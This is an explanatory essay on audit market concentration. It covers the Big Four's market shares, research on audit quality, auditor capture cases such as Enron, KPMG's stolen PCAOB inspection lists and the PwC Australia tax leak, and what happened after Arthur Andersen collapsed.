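Francis, Michas and Seavey (2013), in *Does Audit Market Concentration Harm the Quality of Audited Earnings?*, compared 42 countries. They measured the share of listed companies that the Big Four audit as a group separately from how unevenly the four divide that business, which a single concentration figure combines. Big Four clients reported better-quality earnings where the group's share was larger, but worse-quality earnings where one or two of the four dominated the others.

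In two hypothetical countries, the Big Four audit 90 percent of the market. In the first, each firm has 22.5 percent, and together they contribute 2,025 points to the Herfindahl index. In the second, their shares are 60, 10, 10 and 10 percent, and they contribute 3,900 points. Francis and colleagues' results give reason to worry mainly about the second country, even though the Big Four's combined share is the same in both.

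Britain resembles the first country, at least overall, since the four firms earn nearly equal shares of FTSE 350 audit fees. One firm could still dominate the audits of an industry such as banking or oil, which is closer to the situation Numan and Willekens studied.

The comparison across countries can't prove cause either. Countries where the Big Four have a large joint share may also have stricter courts and more demanding investors, which would improve accounts whoever audited them. The researchers allowed for differences between countries, but with 42 countries they had limited ability to separate one influence from another. The evidence on how evenly the four divide the market is somewhat more convincing, because it is harder to see why good laws would lead to four firms of similar size.

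### How much of the difference comes from the clients

Many studies find that Big Four clients have fewer abnormal accruals than clients of smaller firms and do better on other measures of audit quality. But the Big Four tend to audit large, established businesses, whose accounts might look better under any auditor because these companies have more experienced accounting staff and steadier results.

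Lawrence, Minutti-Meza and Zhang (2011) tested whether the Big Four's apparent advantage in audit quality comes from their clients in *Can Big 4 versus Non-Big 4 Differences in Audit-Quality Proxies Be Attributed to Client Characteristics?* They matched Big Four clients with similar clients of smaller firms and compared the pairs on abnormal accruals, the return investors demanded for holding the shares, and the accuracy of analysts' forecasts. After matching, the differences were no longer statistically significant. They concluded that the Big Four's apparent advantage on these measures largely reflected differences between clients, especially in size.

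Matching works only where both kinds of auditor have comparable clients. The Big Four audit nearly all of the largest American companies, so those companies had almost no matches, and the finding is most informative about middle-sized companies. The result also depends on how the companies are matched. DeFond, Erkens and Zhang (2017), in *Do Client Characteristics Really Drive the Big N Audit Quality Effect?*, tried many reasonable ways to match companies and found that most still showed an advantage for clients of the largest firms on most measures.

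Selection probably explains some, but not all, of the gap. For a middle-sized company, a challenger firm may be nearly as good a choice as a Big Four firm. Hardly any challenger has audited a multinational bank, so the accounting data can't show how well one would do.

### What inspectors find now

The UK regulator, the FRC, inspected 116 audits in its latest cycle and judged that 79 percent needed no more than limited improvements, according to its *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026). The six largest firms (the Big Four, BDO and Forvis Mazars) did far better than the other auditors of public interest entities.

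| Inspection year | Largest six firms: no more than limited improvements | Other firms: no more than limited improvements |
|---|---|---|
| 2021/22 | 74% | 22% |
| 2022/23 | 76% | 38% |
| 2023/24 | 74% | 21% |
| 2024/25 | 86% | 38% |
| 2025/26 | 83% | 46% |

The figures for the other firms are based on very few audits. In 2025/26 the FRC inspected 13, of which six met the standard, and one more would have raised the score by almost eight percentage points. If the 13 were a random sample, the true pass rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 75 percent. The firms in the sample also vary from year to year. The gap has narrowed, but it has appeared in all five years, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

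Inspection results also differ among the largest six firms. At each of the Big Four, at least 89 percent of inspected audits met the standard for the second year running, compared with 50 percent at BDO in both years. BDO's *ARAQ (Annual Review of Audit Quality) report* (2026) lists seven of 14 audits as good or needing limited improvements, six as needing improvements, and one as needing significant improvements. The FRC called the level of recurring findings at the firm unacceptable.

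BDO is the clearest case of growing competition in the UK, having gained more ground among British listed companies than any other challenger, but it has also had some of the weakest inspection results among the large firms. It may have grown faster than it could train people, or taken on difficult audits that other firms were glad to lose. Either way, shareholders gained a choice of auditor but often got a poorer audit, at least for a time.

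Complexity does not seem to explain the gap in audit quality between large and small firms. The Big Four audit the most difficult companies and score well. The FRC also inspected a sample of the largest six firms' lower-risk audits this year and found no significant difference in quality from their high-risk ones. Still, the FRC thinks the size and difficulty of public interest audits may partly explain why smaller firms do worse on them. When the professional bodies inspected less demanding audits, such as those of private companies and charities, 92 percent met their standard at both the largest six firms and the others.

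A likelier explanation is that smaller firms have invested less in the systems that keep audits consistent. When it published the review, the FRC (2026) said that the gap between the largest and smallest firms persisted particularly in developing and investing in these systems. Sirois and colleagues' theory would predict this, since a system for training staff and monitoring audits costs much the same whether a firm uses it for ten audits or a thousand. However, good systems do not guarantee good audits. *Audit quality remains strong in 2026* (CPIA, 2026), a commentary from a British audit body, describes continuing problems with auditing revenue and impairment (whether an asset is still worth what the accounts say). Auditing these well depends on whether an auditor is prepared to challenge management's estimates. Firms told the FRC that the causes included relying too much on the previous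 year's work and a tendency to look for evidence that confirmed what the team already believed.

American inspectors found a similar divide in 2025. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) gives results from 780 audits at 143 firms. The figures are the percentage of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion, so lower is better.

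| Firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Big Four, US | 20% | 8% |
| Six largest US firms in global networks (including the Big Four) | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms with more than 100 public company clients | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms with 100 or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |

Among the Big Four, Deloitte and EY each had a rate of 5 percent, PwC 9 percent and KPMG 13 percent (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). The next two firms, BDO USA and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34 and 33 percent. Although they are much larger than most other American audit firms, they did about as badly as the group of smallest firms in the table.

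The improvement was so rapid that some observers doubt it. EY's rate fell from 37 percent in 2023 to 28 in 2024 and then to 5, and the firm told Ho and Flook that the result came directly from a $1 billion investment in technology and talent. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), a sceptical commentary on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, puts the odds that chance produced the Big Four's improvement at about 1 in 14,000. The writer notes that the SEC had replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget and staff, and that audit firms can ask the board to change a draft report before publication. All four reports had the same date the previous year, but this time the dates were spread over nine weeks, which could mean that some firms had contested the findings. The writer admits that this is speculation, since the process is secret.

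In Jha's figures, the rate fell furthest, in percentage points, at mid-sized American firms outside the global networks, which does not suggest that the PCAOB favoured the Big Four. The rate rose slightly at foreign members of the global networks. Inspectors elsewhere have seen no improvement similar to that at the American firms. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that in the latest survey by the international forum of audit regulators, the share of inspected listed company audits with at least one finding has risen since 2022. Either the American firms changed or the PCAOB changed how it inspected them, but the published results don't show which. The PCAOB's chair has said that staff are looking for the causes.

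A longer run of the American figures also gives reason not to infer much about concentration from inspection results. The Big Four's deficiency rate was 12 percent in 2020, 16 percent in 2021, and 26 percent in both 2022 and 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). It then fell to 20 percent and later to 8 percent. There were four large firms throughout, so a change in their number can't explain the rise or the fall. In 2025 the PCAOB linked the earlier high rates to the pandemic.

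The gap between large and small firms suggests that an audit firm needs a certain size to do difficult work well. But it does not show that a country is better off with four such firms than with eight, since each of the Big Eight was already large enough to audit multinational companies.

### Why there is no clean experiment

The effects of concentration are hard to isolate. In an ideal experiment, researchers would merge audit firms in randomly chosen countries and compare audits there with audits elsewhere ten years later. But the mergers of 1989 and 1998 joined international networks, so they affected many countries at about the same time, and the firms chose partners whose clients and offices suited them. Andersen's collapse was sudden, which would normally make its effects easier to measure, but it coincided with the Enron scandal, a new regulator and a new law.

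Most of the studies compare places or companies in a period when the number of large firms did not change. They can show whether audits are worse in a more concentrated city or industry, though it is often unclear why it became concentrated. They can't predict what would happen with three large firms, because no large market has had only three. GAO found that concentration had little effect on fees when there were four or five large firms, but the effect could be much larger after another merger.

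The evidence on whether having fewer audit firms weakens checks on companies is mixed, although many regulators believe it does. Some studies find harm and others find better audits, and the methods are not good enough to show that either group is wrong. The findings of Francis and colleagues and of Numan and Willekens are the most useful for thinking about AI, because both concern the distance between an auditor and its nearest rivals. If AI makes all four large firms more efficient at roughly the same pace, past research gives little reason to expect worse audits. If one firm gets so far ahead that the other three can't offer a comparable service, its clients will probably pay more, and their accounts may be less reliable.

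## How auditors come to serve those they check

An auditor with strong reasons to please its client may find a serious error and not report it. It then serves the people it should be checking, which is called capture. The pressure to keep quiet can come from the audit fee, other services the firm sells to the same client, the firm's ties to the inspectors who review its work, or its work for governments.

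### The client pays the bill

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, explained why fees tempt auditors to favour their clients and why larger firms might be less susceptible. In the first year, an auditor spends a lot of time learning the client's business. A new auditor would have to do the same, so the existing one can charge a little more than its yearly costs without losing the client. Economists call this extra profit a quasi-rent. The auditor loses it if the client leaves, so a client can threaten to leave to get a favourable report.

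An auditor with many clients earns this profit on each of them. If outsiders catch it cheating for one client, it loses part of its profit from the others, so those profits act as a bond against cheating.

A simplified version of the argument fits in one line. Suppose all clients are equally profitable. Let *d* be the chance that a client leaves if the auditor reports honestly, *p* the chance that a dishonest report comes to light, and *f* the share of the other clients that leave when it does. For an auditor with *N* clients, honesty pays when

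p × f × (N − 1) > d

If *d* is 50 percent, *p* is 5 percent and *f* is 20 percent, the auditor needs more than 50 other clients before honesty is more profitable than giving in. A firm with 20 clients gains by giving in, while a firm with 1,000 would expect to lose about 20 times what it gained. The figures are invented, but they show why the sizes of both the auditor and the client matter. If the client is worth as much as ten ordinary ones, the auditor needs more than 500 others.

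The best argument that large audit firms are more independent is that they depend little on any one client. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, studied 6,747 US companies audited by the largest firms in 1996. No firm's biggest client accounted for as much as 0.2 percent of the total sales of the companies that firm audited.

However, a local office negotiates with the client and signs the opinion. The same companies used 499 offices, which averaged 13.5 listed clients each, and some had only one. The average client accounted for about 8 percent of the sales that its office audited. With the invented figures above, an office with 14 clients would be better off giving in. The firm as a whole would still lose, but partners in other cities would bear most of the loss. A large firm's independence therefore depends on how well its head office can keep its local offices independent.

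Reynolds and Francis tested whether local offices gave in to large clients. Among 2,439 companies that were losing money or had negative operating cash flow, auditors gave 224 a going-concern warning. Companies that were large relative to their office's other clients were more likely to receive one. Larger clients also had smaller accruals, another sign that auditors were strict with them.

The researchers' explanation was that auditors fear lawsuits and lost reputation, and both are much worse when a big client fails. If General Motors shareholders had sued over a 10 percent fall in the company's value, their claim would have exceeded any audit firm's annual worldwide revenue. The simple inequality leaves out the risk of lawsuits, which gives auditors more reason to be honest, especially with their largest clients.

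The test is limited by its measure of a client's importance, the logarithm of sales, which counts a company with a hundred times the sales of another as only somewhat more important. It also assumed that auditors were objective about their smaller clients. Francis, who held a professorship named after KPMG, sent the draft to the SEC in September 2000 as evidence in the SEC's debate over auditors' consulting work. But later research mostly supports the result. Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) cite another study that found the same pattern. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2010), in *Audit Office Size, Audit Quality, and Audit Pricing*, found that larger offices did better audits than smaller ones, even after allowing for the size of the whole firm.

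Individual partners may depend on a client more than their firm does. Chen, Sun and Wu (2010), in *Client Importance, Institutional Improvements, and Audit Quality in China*, could study individuals because auditors in China sign reports in their own names. Before 2001, auditors were less likely to criticise the accounts of clients who mattered more to them personally. The pattern disappeared after China strengthened its legal protection for investors. Auditors in the United States also depended on fees, but they had more to fear from the courts.

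### Selling other services to audit clients

In 2000 the Houston energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. That was about half of one percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so by DeAngelo's argument the firm should have been able to afford to lose Enron. But Enron was far more important to the Houston office and to David Duncan, the partner who ran the account.

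Andersen also did much of Enron's internal auditing, and it charged millions for advice on the partnerships that Enron used to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. It then audited accounts that depended on that advice. In February 2001 senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. Their notes recorded worries about Enron's accounting and the possibility that fees might reach $100 million a year. They decided to keep Enron. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen's headquarters, had objected to some of Enron's methods, and Andersen took him off Enron matters after Enron complained.

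*PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, a speech about current inspections, described Andersen as a failure of organisation. Partners had gained stronger personal financial incentives and local offices had become more independent, so people at the firm could know the right answer without being able to enforce it. That fits the Bass episode well, although Enron's audit fee alone might have produced the same result.

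Researchers could test the effect of consulting fees more widely after February 2001, when the SEC began requiring companies to publish them. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, studied about 3,000 companies. Those that paid their auditor relatively more for non-audit services had larger abnormal accruals and were more likely to just meet or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts. Share prices also fell slightly when companies disclosed high non-audit fees, suggesting that investors cared a little.

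DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no such effect. Like Reynolds and Francis, they studied financially distressed companies, and they found that auditors who earned more from consulting were no less willing to warn that a client might fail. The researchers thought that the fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed the fees.

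The two studies measured different favours an auditor might do for a client. Accepting an optimistic estimate of bad debts carries little risk, because few outsiders will ever question it. But an auditor who gives a clean opinion to a company that goes bankrupt six months later will probably have to defend it in court. Consulting fees could plausibly persuade an auditor to accept the estimate, but not to give the clean opinion.

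But the accruals result may have another cause. A company that is growing fast or reorganising needs more consultants and tends to have unusual accruals, even if its auditor is strict. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) repeated the work with accruals adjusted for company performance and found no systematic sign that auditors had compromised their independence. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) looked at how often companies restated their accounts. Companies that bought internal audit work or the design of financial computer systems from their auditor did not restate more often, and those that bought tax services restated less often. Only a mixed category of unspecified services was associated with more restatements.

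This research gives fairly good evidence that consulting for audit clients does not usually corrupt the audit. It can't rule out rare disasters, because a sample of a few thousand companies may contain only one or two cases like Enron. Congress restricted such consulting in 2002, mainly in response to Enron and before most of these results were available.

### The audit inspectors

The PCAOB's inspections gave audit firms a new reason to worry about quality, and gave at least one of them a reason to cheat.

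KPMG did badly in PCAOB inspections in the early 2010s. In 2015 it hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB's inspections division. He brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits that inspectors would examine that year and shared it with his new superiors. Another inspector, Cynthia Holder, followed him to KPMG. She obtained further lists from Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the PCAOB and hoped for a job at the firm. In 2016 KPMG received the information after it had signed its audit opinions but while it could still add to the files. Partners secretly had staff go back over the audits on the list. The scheme ended in early 2017, when someone inside KPMG reported it.

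KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over the stolen lists and over staff who cheated on internal training exams. A jury convicted Wada and a senior KPMG partner, David Middendorf, of fraud that year. The convictions were later thrown out, after an appeals court held in another case that a government agency's confidential plans do not count as property under the fraud laws.

The case shows that inspection results can be a poor measure of audit quality, since on the listed audits they reflected how well KPMG had prepared for the inspectors. It also suggests that inspectors' career hopes can weaken oversight, as Sweet, Holder and Wada all either took a job at a firm they had helped to oversee or wanted one.

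Most people who move between audit firms and regulators steal nothing, and regulators need them. An inspector who can judge the quality of a multinational bank's audit has probably worked for one of the Big Four. Congress tried to limit the profession's influence by requiring that exactly two of the PCAOB's five board members be certified public accountants.

Demetrios Logothetis, who became chair of the PCAOB in 2026, spent more than four decades in auditing. He held several leadership roles at EY, including vice chair of global accounts, before retiring from the firm, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. In his speech, under the heading "Reclaiming the Voice of the Profession", he called himself the first permanent chair who had audited public companies. He argued that a chair who knows the work can challenge firms while respecting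 those who share the board's aim of protecting investors.

George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, pointed out on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that Logothetis's chief of staff is also from EY. So is the SEC's chief accountant, who can rule on firms' appeals against inspection findings. EY's deficiency rate fell more steeply in 2025 than any other Big Four firm's. Kramer has no evidence that any of the three intervened, and he asked the PCAOB and the SEC to confirm that they had stood aside. Three posts filled at random from four equal firms would all go to people from the same firm one time in 16, or one time in 64 if there were eight firms.

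### The PCAOB since 2025

The PCAOB has also lost money, staff and political protection. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate dropped that provision. Its chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025, apparently at the request of SEC chair Paul Atkins, according to Canadian Accountant. The SEC later replaced all but one of the board members. JD Supra notes that new administrations commonly change the board.

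The PCAOB's 2026 budget was $362.1 million, 9.4 percent less than the year before. Atkins (2026), in *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, called it a first step in returning the board to its core mission. The SEC cut the chair's pay by 52 percent and other members' by 42 percent, CFO Dive reported. The board expected its staff to shrink from 864 to 817 over the year, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move*. Umesh (2026) reported in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* that in November the board approved a $350 million budget for 2027. That would be about 12 percent below the 2025 level, before adjusting for inflation.

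Changes to inspections may matter more than the money. In May 2026 the board was considering deep cuts to inspection staff, according to a Financial Times report cited in Going Concern's *Friday Footnotes* (2026). Logothetis wants inspectors to focus on each firm's quality control system and use individual audit files mainly to test how it works. He has a reasonable case, since inspectors now judge a whole firm from a small, non-random sample of its audits. But the law keeps criticisms of quality control secret if the firm fixes the problem within a year, so investors could learn less from the new inspections. Logothetis said he did not intend that.

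Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reported that in June the board also proposed dropping a rule that would have made the largest auditors hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control. If both plans go ahead, the board will rely more on the firms' quality systems, and those systems will have one fewer independent check.

Other evidence points against capture. *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the board created five enforcement units in November, including one for firms in the global networks and one for "super intelligence". A regulator that wanted to leave the Big Four alone would have little reason to create a team to investigate them. Some critics also think the old board was too harsh. Christina Ho, a former member, said inspectors faulted audits even when the auditor had reached the right conclusion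 by other means. By her count, 27 percent of enforcement orders from January 2022 to March 2025 concerned minor violations such as reporting failures (Thomson Reuters' *Former PCAOB board member calls for sweeping reforms to audit regulator*).

Senator Elizabeth Warren takes the opposite view. In a May 2026 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), she said auditors and their regulator matter more while the SEC is cutting its own enforcement.

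The pressure on the PCAOB has come mainly from the administration and its allies in Congress, and there is no public evidence that the Big Four arranged it. It fits a general programme of deregulation, which would probably have reached the board even if eight large firms, rather than four, had been auditing American companies. The Big Four may still benefit. Kramer quotes a law firm telling auditors that there has "never been a better time" to challenge inspection findings.

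### Government as a client

Large accounting firms also advise governments, sometimes on the rules that their other clients must follow. In Australia, Peter-John Collins, a senior tax partner at PwC, signed confidentiality agreements with the Treasury while it drafted laws against tax avoidance by multinationals. He shared the plans with colleagues, who used them to sell advice to companies that the laws were aimed at. According to an internal email, the fees from the first round of this work were A$2.5 million.

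The tax office noticed that some multinationals had responded suspiciously fast to the new law. However, the public learned what had happened only in January 2023, after the regulator of tax advisers had banned Collins for two years. A Senate committee published the internal emails that May. PwC's chief executive resigned, and the firm sold its government consulting business for one dollar. Financial Accountant's *The Big Four's towers start to shake* (2025) estimates the lost revenue at US$450 million.

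This was a leak of secrets rather than a bad audit, and the people responsible were mostly tax specialists. It is relevant because the Treasury had asked for help from a firm that earned far more from the companies the Treasury wanted to tax. Governments use such firms because their staff know from working for multinationals how those companies arrange their affairs.

A committee of the Parliament of Australia then held an inquiry into the whole industry. Its chapter on audit, *Competition in the audit sector*, reports that the Big Four audited 96 percent of the 200 largest listed companies in 2022 and collected 99 percent of the fees. Allan Fels, a former head of Australia's competition authority, told the committee that this dominance creates a "relaxed climate" in which people accept conflicts of interest as normal, and makes regulation harder. The committee agreed that there were concerns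 but wanted more evidence. It recommended that the government order a competition inquiry.

Australian governments punished the industry by taking some work back into the public service, and all four firms' Australian revenue fell in 2025. But Financial Accountant also reports that clients who left PwC went to Deloitte and KPMG instead of smaller firms. A government that wants advice from a very large accounting firm can drop only one of the four, or perhaps two, and still have a choice of firms.

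### What fewer firms would change

Clients pay their auditors however many audit firms there are, so the basic conflict of interest exists in any market. Having fewer firms would change how strong the conflict is, and the inequality from DeAngelo's argument shows how.

| Quantity | Probable effect of fewer large firms | Effect on independence |
|---|---|---|
| Clients per firm (*N*) | Rises | Stronger |
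| Chance that a client leaves an honest auditor (*d*) | Falls, because the client has fewer places to go | Stronger |
| Share of other clients that leave after a scandal (*f*) | Falls for the same reason | Weaker |
| Chance that a dishonest report comes to light (*p*) | Probably falls, because fewer outsiders can judge the work | Weaker |

Firms that already have hundreds of clients gain little independence by adding more, at least at the level of the whole firm. The gain could be larger for local offices, because a merger between two firms in the same city usually creates a bigger office that depends less on each client.

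Clients' reluctance to leave the Big Four after a scandal may matter more. Ian Gow, an accounting professor who has written a history of the Big Four, told Financial Accountant that the firms now work almost as a shared brand, so when one gets into trouble, its clients move to the other three. The same article cites The Economist's estimate that the firms paid 28 regulatory penalties of several million dollars in the five years after 2019, up from four between 2014 and 2019. All four firms are still in business, and their combined revenue has kept growing.

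Even so, honesty is more profitable for the firm as a whole. Suppose only 5 percent of clients would leave after a scandal, instead of 20 percent. Honesty would then pay for a firm with more than 200 other clients, and each of the Big Four has far more than that. A local office or a single partner would still be the weak point, so it is important that someone outside the firm can spot a bad audit.

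Journalists, insiders, officials and legislators did most to expose the Enron, KPMG and PwC cases, and rival auditors played little part. The German payments company Wirecard is an exception. EY had approved its accounts for years. After newspaper reports of fraud, Wirecard hired KPMG for a special investigation. In April 2020 KPMG said it could not confirm a large part of the business Wirecard had reported, and two months later the company collapsed.

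KPMG could do that because it was large enough to investigate a multinational company and was not its auditor. Each time a large firm disappears, there is one fewer that could do such work, and some of those left will have conflicts of interest. The firms may also go easier on each other. If large companies only move between four auditors, a firm that reports a rival's old mistakes this year knows that the rival will later take over some of its clients and could do the same. Researchers have not shown that this happens, but it would be hard to detect, because the evidence would be errors that nobody reported.

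Concentration probably does the most harm by weakening the regulator. With fewer large audit firms, more of the people who can inspect a difficult audit have worked for the firm being inspected or may want to, and a regulator's chair who steps aside from cases about a former employer misses a larger share of the important ones. The conflict of interest from consulting for audit clients has less to do with the number of firms. Andersen's Houston office depended on Enron when there were five large firms, and it could have done so when there were eight.

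## What happens when one of very few firms fails

Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had stopped auditing listed companies by the end of August 2002. No other global audit firm of that size has collapsed, so Andersen's collapse is the main evidence for what would happen if one of the Big Four failed.

### How Andersen collapsed

In October 2001 Andersen's managers knew that Enron was about to report large losses and that an SEC investigation was likely. On 12 October Nancy Temple, an Andersen lawyer, reminded colleagues of the firm's document policy, which was to keep final audit papers and discard drafts and notes. On 23 October, after the SEC had asked Enron for information, David Duncan told the Enron team to follow the policy. Staff shredded more than a ton of paper and stopped on 9 November, the day after the SEC demanded the firm's records.

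Andersen fired Duncan in January 2002. In March a federal grand jury indicted the whole firm for obstruction of justice, and Duncan later pleaded guilty and testified against it. According to GAO, Andersen audited about 2,400 US public companies when it was indicted. GAO could not establish whether prosecutors had consulted the Justice Department's competition lawyers before charging one of only five large firms.

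Many of Andersen's clients left before the trial. SEC rules suspend convicted felons from practising before the agency, so a conviction would have stopped Andersen from auditing any listed company. A client that stayed might have had to find a new auditor halfway through the year, in competition with the other clients that had waited. Partners also had reason to leave early, because those who stayed faced the same lawsuits and debts with fewer colleagues and less income to pay for them. An accusation can therefore destroy an audit firm by starting a run, as a rumour can at a bank.

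The jury convicted Andersen on 15 June, and the firm gave up its licences on 31 August. In May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge's instructions had allowed the jury to convict even if Andersen's people honestly believed they were acting lawfully, and even if they had no particular investigation in mind when they told staff to discard papers. The Court did not find the firm innocent, but a second trial would have had little point. Overturning the conviction could not bring back the 2,400 clients the firm had lost, whereas the government could have refunded a fine.

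### Where the clients and staff went

GAO traced 1,085 of Andersen's public clients that changed auditor between October 2001 and December 2002.

| Client's total assets | Clients traced | Moved to the Big Four | Moved to other firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $5 billion | 86 | 99% | 1% |
| $1 billion to $5 billion | 185 | 97% | 3% |
| $500 million to $1 billion | 116 | 96% | 4% |
| $100 million to $500 million | 317 | 92% | 8% |
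| Under $100 million | 381 | 71% | 29% |
| All | 1,085 | 87% | 13% |

EY gained 286 of these clients, KPMG 272, Deloitte 221 and PwC 159, though PwC's were the largest on average. Global Crossing, a telecommunications company, was the only client with more than $5 billion in assets to choose a smaller firm, Grant Thornton. The 147 companies that moved to smaller firms went to 52 different ones and held about 2 percent of the assets of all the clients traced. Smaller firms will probably never have a better opportunity than when more than two thousand listed companies suddenly needed new auditors, and they won hardly any of the large ones.

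These figures cover fewer than half of Andersen's public clients. The others may have chosen differently, but the preference among the largest companies was so strong that a full count would probably be similar.

There is less evidence about the staff. GAO surveyed a sample of Fortune 1000 companies, and 34 of those that replied were former Andersen clients. Half of the 34 had moved to the firm their Andersen partner had joined. This made the change easier because the partner already knew the company's business and accounts. But it also meant that some investors who had lost confidence in Andersen had the same person signing the audit under another firm's name.

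### Why prosecutors spared KPMG

KPMG faced criminal charges three years after Andersen's collapse. It had sold tax shelters that let wealthy clients report at least $11 billion in false losses, and prosecutors estimated that the shelters cost the US government $2.5 billion in tax. In August 2005 KPMG admitted wrongdoing, agreed to pay $456 million and accepted an outside monitor. In return, prosecutors signed a deferred prosecution agreement, which meant they would file a charge but drop it if KPMG kept to the terms. They dropped it in early 2007. Meanwhile, they prosecuted several former partners.

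The Attorney General, Alberto Gonzales, explained that convicting an organisation can hurt innocent employees and even the national economy. Prosecutors had also seen what happened to Andersen, and only four large firms remained. But the cases differed in other ways too. Andersen had settled SEC charges over its audits of Waste Management months before the shredding, and its talks with prosecutors broke down, while KPMG cooperated. The number of firms probably influenced the decision, but KPMG might have received a similar agreement even if there had been eight large firms.

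In 2003 GAO warned that audit firms might come to see themselves as "too few to fail". A firm that believes no government will risk closing it has less reason to be careful. Suppose, using invented figures, that closing a firm would deter misconduct that would otherwise cost the public $2 billion. With eight large firms, the disruption from losing one might cost $500 million, so the threat to close it is believable. With four, the disruption might cost $3 billion, so closing the firm would do more harm than good, and the firm knows it. The same reasoning applies whenever the cost of closing a firm rises as the number of firms falls.

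Regulators can impose penalties harsher than a fine but short of closure. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 over its audits of Wirecard and banned it for two years from taking on new audits of public interest entities, though it could keep its existing clients. In 2024 Chinese regulators fined PwC's mainland firm 441 million yuan, about $62 million, and suspended its business for six months. The firm had approved the accounts of the property developer Evergrande, which had overstated its revenue by almost $80 billion over two years. Dozens of companies left PwC that year, including Bank of China.

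The penalties in China and Germany disprove the claim that regulators can only ever fine the Big Four. Both firms survived, and PwC probably lost more from clients leaving than from the fine. But each regulator punished only the national member of a worldwide network. Disruption was also less of a risk in China, where domestic firms outside the Big Four audit most listed companies. Germany's largest companies depend much more on the Big Four, and the German ban covered only new work. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they fit a weaker version of the claim, that regulators punish a firm as hard as the local market can bear.

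Regulators also can't be sure that a temporary ban will have only temporary effects. In 2006 Japan's Financial Services Agency suspended ChuoAoyama, PwC's partner firm and one of the country's four largest auditors, for two months over false accounts at the cosmetics company Kanebo. Clients left, the firm changed its name, another accounting scandal followed at one of its clients, and the firm shut down in 2007. A regulator with only three large firms to oversee might hesitate to impose even a short suspension.

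A ban on new work also leaves companies that did nothing wrong with fewer auditors to choose from. While EY's ban lasted, a listed German company that wanted to change auditor could choose from at most three of the Big Four, and it may already have been using one or two of them.

### How many auditors a company can really choose from

Of the Fortune 1000 companies in GAO's 2008 survey, 82 percent saw three or fewer choices of auditor. That isn't surprising, because there are only four large firms and one of them usually already audits the company. A company that won't consider a smaller firm then has at most three others.

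The share of large companies reporting too few choices rose from 43 percent in the 2003 survey to 57 percent in 2008, although there were four large audit firms in both years. That rise is a better sign that companies felt constrained, though some of it may be chance because the samples differ. The SEC's stricter independence rules may also have contributed. They reduce a company's choice without changing the number of firms, and they were only a few months old at the time of the first survey, so companies may not yet have felt their full effect.

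The services that disqualify an auditor include internal auditing and the design of financial computer systems. Ninety-six percent of large companies used at least one of the Big Four for work other than auditing, though the rules allow much of that work. GAO gives the example of an oil company that has one of the Big Four as its auditor and another as its internal auditor. If the company wants to change auditor, only two of the Big Four are left, and if one of those works only for small oil companies and doesn't bid, only one is left. That firm will probably know it has no competition and can set its fee accordingly.

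The company could cancel another firm's consulting contract so that it can hire that firm as its auditor, but that may not be enough. An auditor generally has to be independent for the whole year the accounts cover, so a firm that designed the company's accounting system in March can't simply take over as auditor in October.

When there are fewer large firms, a company that loses its auditor is more likely to have no eligible large firm to replace it. Suppose each of the other large firms has a one in three chance of being barred. With four large firms, three others remain, and the chance that all are barred is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or about 4 percent. With three large firms, two others remain, and the chance is 1/3 × 1/3, or about 11 percent. If 350 companies lost their auditor, about 13 would have no eligible large firm in the first case and 39 in the second. The real chances are unknown and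 vary between companies, since a bank with many consultants is more likely to run out of eligible firms than a retailer with few.

Officials at a few large companies told GAO that they avoided hiring at least one of the Big Four for work that independence rules bar an auditor from doing, so that they could switch to it. Most companies did not seem to regard these rules as the main constraint on changing auditor. Among large companies that had not changed auditor since 2003, only 9 percent said that the rules were of great or very great importance in that decision, while 44 percent said the same of the time, effort and cost of changing. The rules may matter far more to a company that has to find an auditor at short notice.

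### A market with three large firms

The British audit market would become more concentrated if a large firm failed. In 2024, Deloitte, EY and PwC earned 24, 23 and 27 percent of FTSE 350 audit fees, or 74 percent together, and the Big Four earned 98 percent. If KPMG closed and its clients moved to the other three firms in proportion to their size, those three would earn the 98 percent, and each firm's share would grow by a factor of 98/74, or 1.32.

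| Firm | Share before | Share after | Square of share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 24% | 31.8% | 1,010 |
| EY | 23% | 30.5% | 928 |
| KPMG | 24% | 0% | 0 |
| PwC | 27% | 35.8% | 1,279 |
| Total | 98% | 98% | 3,217 |

If KPMG closed, the Herfindahl index would rise from about 2,400 to about 3,200. Deloitte's closure would have the same effect because the two firms have the same share.

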